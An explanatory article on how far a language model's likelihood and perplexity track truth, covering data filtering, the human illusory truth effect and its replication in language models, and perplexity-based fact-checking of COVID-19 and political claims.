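# Familiarity and truth when language models judge sources by their own likelihood

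## What a language model's likelihood measures

A language model is a program that developers train on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, to predict each word from the words before it. It can then assign a probability to any passage, including one that somebody else wrote, and passages that resemble its training text tend to get higher probabilities. Engineers have used these probabilities to choose training data, check claims and screen documents for planted falsehoods. Some search models and automatic graders also appear to favour high-probability text, although nobody designed them to. Whether these uses and preferences are sensible depends on how closely a text's predictability correlates with its truth.

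### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it spreads a total probability of 1 over all the tokens in its vocabulary. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. After the words "5G communication transmits", a model grounded in reliable text assigns a probability of about 0.7 to "information" and about 0.0002 to "COVID-19".

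The likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens actually in it, each one conditional on everything before it. Every factor is below 1, so a long text has a tiny likelihood whatever it is about. Perplexity corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities and inverting it:

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) write the same quantity as the exponential of the average negative log probability. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally probable tokens at every step.

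If each word counts as one token and a model gives the four words of "Camel humps store water" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.83. If the last word is "fat" instead, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the product falls to 1/1,600 and the perplexity rises to 6.32. Camel humps store fat, so the false sentence has less than half the perplexity of the true one, purely because its ending is more common. These numbers are made up, and a good current model may well give "fat" the higher probability, but the arithmetic is the same for any claim whose popular version is false.

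Averaging also makes a single error harder to detect in a longer document. In the four-token sentence, moving one token from 0.25 to 0.01 multiplies the perplexity by 2.24. In a 400-token document, the same change raises it by only 0.8%, so a single false name or date has little effect. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about errors in a model's own output, for a broad class of Transformers, the standard design for language models. If such a model confidently copies some string correctly at every length, then for long enough strings there is another one that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. The paper is about choosing between models rather than judging texts, but its proof relies on the same averaging over many tokens.

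### What makes a text predictable

Agreement with well-attested facts lowers a text's perplexity. Common phrasing, standard style, repetition, and a context that already contains the claim also lower it, whether or not the claim is true.

A language model's likelihood is some evidence of truth, because web pages support the accepted answer to a textbook question far more often than they contradict it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for documents that matched exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, and had a language model sort the matches. Most neither supported nor refuted the answer, but supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by at least ten to one. A model trained on such text should usually assign a higher likelihood to the true statement than to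 a false one.

A language model's likelihood may reflect more than how often a statement appeared in its training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give 50% of the probability to the correct solution and 50% to all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce, taken together. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. With errors that followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 43.5% to 48.8% depending on the model's size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to answer length. The effect is modest. Models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the correct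 solution even against random errors, and one false rule of a different design received slightly less probability than the correct solution. Still, the contrast suggests that training can lower the probability of scattered mistakes without lowering that of a consistent falsehood, and popular misconceptions are usually consistent.

Models also assign higher likelihood to false statements when the subject matter is familiar. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probabilities that models give to the key word in several kinds of statement. True and false statements generally had the highest probabilities, followed by statements about fictional things and then statements with newly invented content. The ranking therefore separated familiar from unfamiliar content, but not true statements from false ones.

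A sentence's likelihood also depends on its wording. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) analyses a sentence's probability as a mixture of how likely people are to express its message and how well the wording follows the grammar. A common message can outweigh a grammatical error. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", since people seldom write about several moons. The paper recommends comparing only minimal pairs, which are sentences that carry the same message and differ in the one respect under study. The same caution should apply to truth. The two camel sentences differ in one word, so comparing them at least gives information about that word. Two web pages on different subjects by different writers differ in nearly everything, so a difference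 in their likelihoods is hard to attribute to truth.

A text's style can greatly affect its score even when the content stays the same. In one set of texts that *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) examines, a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest perplexity, while a passage made of repetitions and one in very simple language had the lowest. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, ran GPT-2 over text from Wikipedia articles rated "good" or "featured". Deleting the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. Repeating the last ten tokens of each text twelve times made the texts worse but cut the average from 412 to 4.84. Length also affected the score, even though the formula corrects for it, because the model has more context when it predicts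 later tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately and 60.6 when joined.

Context can outweigh every other influence on the likelihood a language model assigns to a text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" before a prediction raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. This matters for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way of answering questions from up-to-date or private documents. A retriever, a model that ranks documents by their estimated relevance to a query, first finds some documents, and the language model then answers with them in its context. A claim in those documents tends to become more predictable to the model because it appears there, whether or not it is true.

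### Four probabilities that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject use "confidence" and "likelihood" for several different quantities. Four of them recur in attempts to get at truth or reliability:

| Quantity | What the model scores | In the camel example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of a text alone | The text, with nothing before it | How predictable is "Camel humps store water"? |
| Likelihood given evidence | The same text, after relevant evidence | How predictable is that sentence after an article on camels? |
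| Answer confidence | The model's own answer to a question | When the model answers that humps store fat, how probable was "fat"? |
| Probability of "true" | The word "true", in reply to a direct question | When a user asks whether the sentence is true, how much probability goes to "true"? |

Lee and colleagues use the likelihood given evidence when they propose perplexity as a measure of falseness. Answer confidence has a longer history in work on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Jiang, Araki and colleagues found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the probability of "true", which they called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model propose an answer and then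 estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Larger models were well calibrated on true/false questions in a suitable format.

A standard way to compare such scores is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a score ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A working filter also needs a cutoff between true and false, which the AUC doesn't provide.

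Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured several of these scores on 48,680 short statements in eight languages, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. Perplexity alone had an AUC of 0.72 in English and 0.64 on average across the languages. An AUC of 0.72 means that when one true and one false English statement are drawn at random, the true one has the lower perplexity about 72% of the time. This is well above the 50% expected by chance, but well below what a fact-checker would need. P(True), computed as the share of "true" against "false", had an AUC of 0.74 in English and 0.69 on average.

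Their own method scores a statement once after words that introduce it as factual and once after words that introduce it as non-factual, then takes the difference. It reached 0.78 in English and 0.69 on average. Neither likelihood alone did better than 0.63, so the gain came from the comparison, probably because subtraction removes the contribution that common words and phrasing make to both scores. The method again follows the logic of the minimal pair, holding the wording fixed and changing only the framing.

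Short statements of this kind are probably an easy test for plain perplexity, since they are simple and fairly uniform. On longer text, perplexity can be unrelated to accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds no correlation between the perplexity of passages that models wrote about scientific topics and the passages' FactScore, a measure of factual accuracy. Models trained with a privacy technique often wrote text with lower perplexity than the ordinary model did, and that text was less accurate on average.

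### How low perplexity came to stand for quality

The habit of treating low perplexity as a sign of good text comes in large part from how training data is prepared. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, sorted billions of web pages from Common Crawl by perplexity. For each of 48 languages, they trained a simple language model on Wikipedia, scored the web pages in that language with it, and split them into equal thirds. Journalism and other well-written text fell in the lowest-perplexity third, while lists of keywords had high perplexity. Word representations trained on the lowest-perplexity third of the English pages scored 77.9% on a standard analogy test, compared with 62.0% for those trained on the highest-perplexity third.

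*CCNet* called perplexity a "relative good proxy for quality". However, some valid text, such as blog comments and specialist forums, ended up in the worst-scoring third because its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, so *CCNet* did not use the score to remove anything. *CCMatrix* (2019) later followed the same procedure to collect translated sentences, but kept only the documents with low perplexity.

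Later work on data selection dropped the idea that lower perplexity is better. In *When Less is More* (2023), keeping the middle of the perplexity range worked well, and better than keeping the bottom. *SynthCoder* (2025), on training models to complete computer code, discards the lowest and highest 5% of examples by perplexity, on the grounds that the model has already mastered the most predictable examples and the least predictable contain more errors. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) replaced perplexity with simple word-frequency statistics. Their filter gave better average results over 20 benchmarks and took a quarter of an hour on a corpus where perplexity filtering took 216 GPU hours. They also point out that perplexity can let repetitive noise through, as the experiments on repetition would suggest.

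Mohri and colleagues question whether training data should be filtered at all. On a sample of 670 million tokens, sufficiently large models that trained for long enough did better on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions. None of the five filters used perplexity. The researchers estimate that the result would hold for the full archive only at around 10³⁰ computing operations, about two thousand times their figure for the largest current training runs. They also make an exception for false text, since they expect that a model that sees "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. In this research, "quality" means usefulness for training, which doesn't require a text to be true.

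### Claims and their sources

Truth is a property of a claim, while credibility and reliability are properties of a source. Credibility is how believable people or systems judge the source to be, and reliability is how often it is right. The three often don't match. For example, a reliable newspaper sometimes prints an error, and an unreliable website publishes many true sentences. A likelihood computed from a text's words reflects the source's reliability only to the extent that reliability shows in the writing.

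A text's factual reliability may hardly affect its likelihood. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used to select training text for GPT-3. The filter was a classifier rather than a perplexity score, but it too gave higher scores to text that resembled reference text, in this case Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between their scores. Subject and style made much more difference. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored some 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those using "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower.

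Lee and colleagues handled credibility with a separate rule. Before their model scored any claim, they discarded evidence that quoted internet memes or social media posts.

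## How people take ease of reading for truth, and whether models do the same

People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to read or hear, even if the ease comes from legible print or from having seen the statement half an hour earlier. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Its best-known consequence is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. Research on the effect goes back to the 1970s and includes a formal defence of fluency as a guide to truth. The conditions for that defence apply equally to a language model's likelihood. Since 2023, researchers have also run the experiments on language models.

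### Repetition, print and belief

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, first showed that people rate statements as more likely to be true when they are repeated. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether each of 60 statements was true and said how certain they were. The statements covered subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and were plausible but too obscure for most college students to know. Only some were repeated in later sessions. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

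Memory could explain part of this, since someone who recalls having heard a claim before may reasonably take that as a sign that several sources agree on it. But *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews evidence that people also rate repeated statements as truer when they don't recognise them. In one experiment it describes, from Begg, Anas and Farinacci's *Dissociation of processes in belief* (1992), half of the statements came from a male source and half from a female one, and the experimenters told participants that everything from one of the two was false. Participants later judged statements from the false source true more often than they did new statements. Anyone who remembered where such a statement came from should have rejected it, so participants apparently still found the statements somewhat familiar but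 had forgotten their source.

Reber and Schwarz, in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), produced a similar effect without repetition. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out either strongly or moderately from the background, and people were more likely to judge the high-contrast statements true. According to Reber and Unkelbach, people also found the rhyming saying "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than the same saying with "conjointly" at the end. Colour contrast has nothing to do with whether a statement is true, just as the missing full stop that raised GPT-2's perplexity had little to do with the quality of the text.

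People make this mistake because they notice that a text is easy to read but not why. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, points out that incoherent arguments, poor light and tiredness can all make a text hard to follow, and that the difficulty feels much the same in each case. In one experiment he describes, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise to be harder. People rely less on the feeling of ease or difficulty when they trace it to something irrelevant. They rely on it more when ease changes from one item to the next, and Reber and Unkelbach cite work in which fluency affected judged truth most when an easy statement followed a run of harder ones.

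Repetition seems to affect more than one stage of the judgement. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyses response times with a diffusion model, which treats a true-or-false decision as evidence building up until it reaches one of two thresholds. People read repeated questions faster and started out closer to answering "true". When the analysis included reading time, the evidence for "true" also built up faster.

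### How large the effect is

Researchers usually express the illusory truth effect in standard deviations of the truth ratings. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies. On average, ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounter, and repeated statements were rated 0.50 standard deviations higher than new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Results varied a great deal between studies, depending, for example, on what people had to do when they first saw a statement and whether anything indicated that it was true or false.

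If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 0.37 means that a random repeated statement gets a higher rating than a random new one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. This is a modest influence. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. True news scored 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news, about three times the size of the repetition effect. Under the same assumption, a true item would outscore a false one 79% of the time. Participants were also better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, so they leaned towards doubt overall. The comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different materials and tasks, but it makes it unlikely that familiarity dominates people's judgements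 of news.

Familiarity can increase belief in false news. In *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news* (2018), Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found that a single earlier exposure made fake headlines seem more accurate.

Repetition can increase people's belief in a statement even when they already know the relevant facts, as Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). Researchers had long assumed that knowledge prevents this, so that repetition would persuade nobody that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. The team also compared two accounts of how people judge whether a statement is true. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing relevant. In the other, fluency can settle the answer before knowledge has any effect. The second account fitted their data better. In *Repetition increases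 perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (2019), Fazio, Rand and Pennycook concluded that repetition increases belief in all statements, including obviously false ones.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes which of the two comes first. It revises both accounts, finds that they explain seven earlier data sets about equally well, then reports two new experiments designed to separate them. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. The effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. In the second, 126 students saw a helpful or irrelevant fact before each statement. The helpful facts made them much more accurate but left the repetition effect about the same size. The account that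 puts knowledge first fitted better in both experiments. The mechanism is still disputed, but the measurements differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Even in the 2025 experiments, repetition slightly raised belief in statements that almost everyone could see were false.

### When ease is good evidence

Experimenters who study the effect usually repeat true and false statements equally often, which guarantees that familiarity is useless as a guide to truth. Reber and Unkelbach object that life outside the laboratory may not be like that. They take their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs often enough. They set the bar at better than chance, so fluency passes if a fluent statement is true more than half the time. Bayes' theorem gives that probability:

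P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

P(true) is the share of statements that are true, and P(fluent | true) is the share of true statements that feel fluent. Their product is the share of all statements that are both true and fluent. In the same way, P(false) × P(fluent | false) is the share that are false and fluent. A fluent statement is more likely to be true than false whenever the first product is larger than the second.

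Suppose half of all statements are true, and 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones feel fluent. Out of 100 true and 100 false statements, 60 true and 30 false ones feel fluent. A fluent statement is therefore true with probability 60/90, or about 0.67, while one that isn't fluent is true with probability 40/110, or about 0.36.

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has already met, and assume that each exposure adds the same fluency whether or not the statement is true. The two fluency terms in Bayes' theorem are then equal and cancel, which leaves P(true | fluent) = P(true). On these assumptions, a fluent statement is probably true if most of the statements the person has met are true.

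This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. If 90% of the statements a person has encountered are true, then 90% of the fluent ones are true, but so are 90% of the rest. Fluency therefore doesn't help the person decide which of these statements to doubt. The argument supports a general trust in statements one has encountered, and fluency matters only as a sign of having encountered them. Reber and Unkelbach don't claim more than this, and they say explicitly that being justified in believing fluent statements doesn't justify disbelieving new ones.

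One of their footnotes reports a reviewer's calculation that shows the opposite case. The reviewer counted all possible statements, of which only one in a thousand is true, and supposed that a third of the true ones and one in a thousand of the false ones are fluent. A fluent statement is then true with a probability of about 0.25. Fluency has raised the probability 250-fold, which makes it extremely informative, and yet the statement is still probably false. Whether a cue separates truth from falsehood depends on the difference in fluency between true and false statements. Whether to believe a fluent statement depends on the share of true statements as well. The two can come apart in either direction, as these invented cases show:

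| Share of statements that are true | True ones that are fluent | False ones that are fluent | Chance that a fluent one is true | Chance that a non-fluent one is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 33% | 13% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |

In the last row, false statements are more fluent than true ones, as might happen when writers make false text fluent on purpose. A reader would then do better to believe the statements that are hard to read. The same arithmetic applies to a language model's likelihood if "fluent" is replaced by "below some perplexity cutoff".

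Reber and Unkelbach also estimate how accurate people would be if they used fluency as they do in experiments. In the study they draw on, 71 students judged 120 difficult statements, half of which they had seen 30 minutes earlier, and called 58.7% of the repeated statements true. If people accept 60% of fluent statements regardless of which are true, and 90% of fluent statements are in fact true, their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. This is above chance, as the argument requires, but far below the 90% they would reach by accepting every fluent statement. The calculation therefore supports fluency as a cue to truth more than it supports the way people use it.

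Reber and Unkelbach offer two reasons to expect true statements to be more fluent. First, there is one correct figure for the present height of the pyramid of Cheops and any number of wrong ones, so people should meet the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. Second, true statements fit together, and other experiments have found that people process coherent material more easily. The first reason resembles Krestnikov's finding that training favoured correct solutions over scattered errors but not over consistent ones. Reber and Unkelbach add the same qualification, that true statements should prevail "unless a specific falsehood is established". The belief that camels store water in their humps is one such falsehood.

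They acknowledge that they have little direct evidence. On the share of statements that are true, they cite reference works such as Wikipedia and a cancer database, where one study found errors in less than 2% of cases. But few people get most of their information from reference works. They name advertising and political campaigns as places where the condition may fail, since both depend on repetition and neither has to be accurate. People may also forget that a source was untrustworthy and go on believing what it told them, as in the experiment with the male and female sources.

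### People can learn that ease means falsehood

If people trust fluency because fluent statements have usually been true in their experience, different experience should change the habit. Unkelbach tested this in *Reversing the truth effect* (2007), which Reber and Unkelbach summarise. Participants were first trained on obviously true or false statements, such as "A day has 24 h." and "Aluminum is heavier than gold." One group saw every true statement in high contrast and every false one in low contrast, and a second group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged obscure statements in high or low contrast. The first group believed the easy-to-read statements more often, as people usually do, while the second group believed the hard-to-read ones more often.

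The reversal also carried over to a different kind of ease. Some participants learned in training that high contrast went with falsehood, and when they later saw repeated statements in the test, they took repetition as a sign of falsehood. They must have learned what the feeling of ease meant in that setting, whatever caused it, and not just a rule about colours. This supports the view that people also learn the usual link between fluency and truth. It also shows that a new setting can quickly override that link, which can be useful but also means a person may learn the wrong lesson from a few unrepresentative examples.

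Context can have the same effect without any training. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020) showed people 20 statements, then asked whether each of those and 20 new ones had previously served as fake news on social media. In the larger of two such experiments, with 152 participants, people said yes for 56% of the repeated statements and 41% of the new ones. A third experiment, with 200 participants, left out social media. When asked whether a statement was true, people said yes for 69% of repeated statements and 51% of new ones. When asked whether it was false, they said yes for 40% of repeated statements and 48% of new ones, so repetition doesn't just make people agree with whatever they are asked.

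Corneille and colleagues conclude that people interpret the feeling of familiarity differently in different settings, and can learn to distrust it. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, since participants asked about fake news were also judging whether a statement had been in circulation, which is more likely if the statement is familiar. The participants' judgements became no more accurate. Whether the statements were true made no reliable difference in any of the three experiments, presumably because people knew too little about them, and any fluency the statements had from everyday life did not help people tell true from false.

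A filter that treats low perplexity as a sign of truth is less flexible than Unkelbach's participants. It applies the same rule to encyclopedia articles and propaganda unless someone remeasures how perplexity relates to truth for each new kind of text.

### The same experiment on language models

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) gave the same test of the illusory truth effect to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. The simulated participants were runs of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers wrote 100 new statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated 32 statements in a first round and 32 in a second, half of which had already appeared in the first. The ratings in both rounds covered truth, interest, importance and sentiment (from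 very sad to very cheerful).

The additional scales help identify what repetition changes. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tend to like things more when they have encountered them before, which is called the mere exposure effect. If repetition raises ratings on every scale, this effect is enough to explain the result, but if only the truth ratings rise, repetition is changing belief.

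Griffin and colleagues found the second pattern in both people and GPT-3. They described the results with a straight line:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when it is new, r′ is its average after an earlier exposure, and 3.5 is the middle of the six-point scale. The offset is the gain for a statement that starts at 3.5, and the tilt is the change in that gain for each point higher a statement starts. For truth, the offset was 0.26 in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. The tilt was −0.15 in people and −0.18 in GPT-3, so statements that already seemed true gained less. For people, a statement that started at 2 would gain about 0.49 points and one that started at 5 only about 0.04. Neither people nor GPT-3 showed a significant offset on the other three scales. The offset for truth also disappeared in both when the first round had included truth ratings, so the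 effect may depend on seeing a statement without having to judge it.

GPT-3 responded to repetition much as people did, but its truth ratings could be quite different from theirs. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the top rating, 6.0, while people gave it 2.0.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four later models on the same 100 statements to see whether language models could stand in for people in simulations of how misinformation spreads. In each run, the model first played a social media user scrolling through five news feeds of four posts each, who could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and 15 others appeared once each as filler. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The researchers varied the filler and repeated the runs for each statement,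 each of the four scales and, where possible, two settings of the randomness in the model's output, collecting 336,000 ratings in total.

Their estimates of how much higher, or lower, the models rated repeated statements than new ones fall into four patterns:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment | Bouleimen and colleagues' interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 | Illusory truth |
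| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 | Mere exposure |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 | Small truth effect, reversed mere exposure |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 | No effect on truth |

All of these differences are statistically significant except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance. The randomness setting made no difference.

Gemma and Qwen responded to repetition similarly, despite their different labels. Repetition raised Qwen's truth ratings slightly more than Gemma's. Qwen is classed as showing mere exposure because its importance ratings rose even further, and Gemma as showing illusory truth because its truth ratings rose most. But Gemma's sentiment ratings also rose by 0.70 points, so only 0.28 points of the increase in its truth ratings are specific to truth. The people in Griffin and colleagues' experiment showed no significant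 increase on any scale except truth, so Gemma resembles them less closely than GPT-3 did. The distinction may matter little to someone worried about misinformation, because both models rated a claim about one point truer on a seven-point scale after seeing it in five feeds that contained no evidence for it.

GPT-5-nano is the clearest counterexample. Showing it a statement five times did not change its truth ratings and lowered its ratings of how interesting the statement was. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that training decisions matter more here than a model's size or family, but their design can't confirm this because the four models differ in many ways at once. They chose small models because these are fast enough for simulations with many agents. They expect that larger models and ones that reason before answering may behave differently.

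Repetition also explained little of the variation in ratings. Repetition, the scale and the model together accounted for 6.4%, while differences between statements accounted for 24.3% and differences between runs, such as which filler posts surrounded the statement, accounted for 25.3%. The measured effect of repetition may therefore differ considerably from one feed to another.

### Repetition in a prompt and the feeling of ease

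These experiments share a design with the human ones, but repetition works differently for the model. A person who saw a statement last week has no copy of it to consult, but finds it easier to read for having seen it before, and may not know why. A language model keeps nothing from one separate prompt to the next. Griffin and colleagues therefore decided against showing GPT-3 the statements in one prompt and testing it in another, because no effect could appear. Instead, their second prompt told the model which statements it had rated earlier and what ratings it had given.

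GPT-3 therefore had a written record of its earlier encounter with each statement, whereas the participants in the experiment with male and female sources seem to have forgotten theirs. It was closer to a person who recognises a claim and takes that as a reason to believe it. In the social media simulation, the earlier feeds also remained in the model's context, along with anything the model had written about the repeated post. A model that had shared a claim or commented on it approvingly might later rate it as true only because that rating was consistent with its earlier response.

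It is also unclear whether predictability had anything to do with the ratings. Repeating a statement in the context makes it more predictable, but to rate its truth, the model has to predict which number should follow a question about it, and that number need not rise with the statement's likelihood. If it rose automatically, all four models should have rated the repeated statements as clearly truer, and GPT-5-nano did not. Neither research team reports the statements' likelihoods, so we can't tell whether the statements that became most predictable also had the largest increases in truth ratings. The results do show that some models rate a claim as truer after seeing it repeatedly. In other experiments, repetition has reversed a model's choice between two conflicting sources.

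A model's training is a closer counterpart to a person's history of exposure. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 further on the statements, so that the exposure would change its parameters, but they thought this would be more like learning facts at school than like the standard experiment. Yet it closely resembles how a model picks up a popular misconception from the web. The model is trained on many pages that repeat the claim and ends up assigning it a higher likelihood, usually with no usable record of which pages made it or how reliable they were.

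That likelihood has the same weakness as a feeling of ease, since you can't tell from either one what caused it. Engineers have one advantage over readers, because they can compare a claim's scores in different contexts, as Srey and colleagues did. A reader can only try to discount the feeling of familiarity, and usually doesn't know by how much.

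## Fact-checkers that score claims by perplexity

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had almost no labelled claims about the disease for training a fact-checking program. To address this shortage, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed giving a language model trusted evidence, measuring how predictable each claim then is, and treating unpredictable claims as false. *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2021) simplified the method and tested it on more claims. Both papers rely mainly on GPT-2, which is long obsolete, but they remain the clearest statement of the case for using perplexity to measure falseness.

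### From evidence to verdict

As in the earlier 5G example, the 2020 method assumes that a model grounded in accurate text will find false claims surprising. GPT-2 suited the experiment because its training data predate the pandemic. Anything it knew about COVID-19 had to come from the evidence. The method has four steps:

1. For each claim, a keyword search finds the ten most relevant sentences in a trusted collection. For scientific claims, this was a set of some 59,000 scholarly articles about coronaviruses. For political claims, it was the material that journalists at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, had gathered about them, without the journalists' own conclusions.
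2. A filter discards poor evidence. Besides quotations from memes and social media posts, it removes statements by the person who made the claim, exact repetitions of the claim, and questions. The best three sentences that remain become the evidence.
3. The researchers train GPT-2 on the evidence for all the claims together, without showing it the claims or their labels.
4. They compute each claim's perplexity and call the claim false if the score is above a threshold. They tuned the threshold by cross-validation, and for the scientific claims it came out between 15 and 24.

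The 2021 version drops the training step and puts the evidence directly before the claim in the model's context. The score is then:

PPL(claim | evidence) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_C)^(−1/C)

C is the number of tokens in the claim, and each p is the probability of one token given all the evidence and the earlier part of the claim. The evidence affects each of these probabilities, but the score leaves out the probabilities of the evidence's own tokens, so long or badly written evidence doesn't directly raise it. The researchers chose the threshold using 2, 10 or 50 labelled examples. They also renamed the labels "supported" and "unsupported", which describes the task better. A claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes counts as unsupported.

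To motivate the method, Lee and colleagues list the perplexities that GPT-2 assigns to six claims when given no evidence. "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" scores 96.74, and changing "prevents" to "helps" raises the score to 201.10. Only that word differs, so it must account for the increase. Another true claim, "Chicago is one of the cities in the United States", scores 43.92. The two true claims therefore differ by a factor of 2.2, slightly more than the factor of 2.1 between the true and false claims about hands. A fact-checker that uses one threshold for every claim has to handle differences among true claims as well as differences between true and false ones.

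### Results beside a constant guess

A fact-checker should at least beat the majority-class baseline, a program that always gives the most common label. The table shows both papers' results with the smallest GPT-2, using 50 labelled examples for the 2021 rows. FEVER is a public collection of claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. For each label, F1 combines the share of that label's claims that a program finds with how often the program is right when it uses the label. Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores.

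| Test | Claims | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Macro-F1 | Baseline macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific, 2020 | 142 | 75.4% | 71.1% | 69.8% | 41.6% |
| Political, 2020 | 340 | 74.4% | 77.4% | 58.8% | 43.6% |
| Scientific, 2021 | 172 | 74.7% | 58.7% | 73.8% | 37.0% |
| Political, 2021 | 340 | 73.6% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 43.6% |
| FEVER, 2021 | 6,666 | 67.5% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 33.3% |

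In 2020, the method classified about 107 of the 142 scientific claims correctly, while calling every claim false would have got 101 right. On the political claims, the method got about ten fewer right than calling every claim false would have. The 2020 paper doesn't give this comparison. It reports an F1 of 83.1% for detecting false scientific claims, which is the same score as calling every claim false. The researchers tried several lengths of training on the evidence and reported the one that scored best, which probably inflates the results slightly.

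The method compares better with a constant guess on macro-F1, because a constant guess finds none of the claims with the other label. The macro-F1 figures show that perplexity carries some information about which claims are true, even among the political ones. The 2021 tests also had more balanced labels. Accuracy on the scientific claims hardly changed between the two papers, but the margin over the baseline grew from 4 points to 16, mainly because the newer test set contained 30 more true claims.

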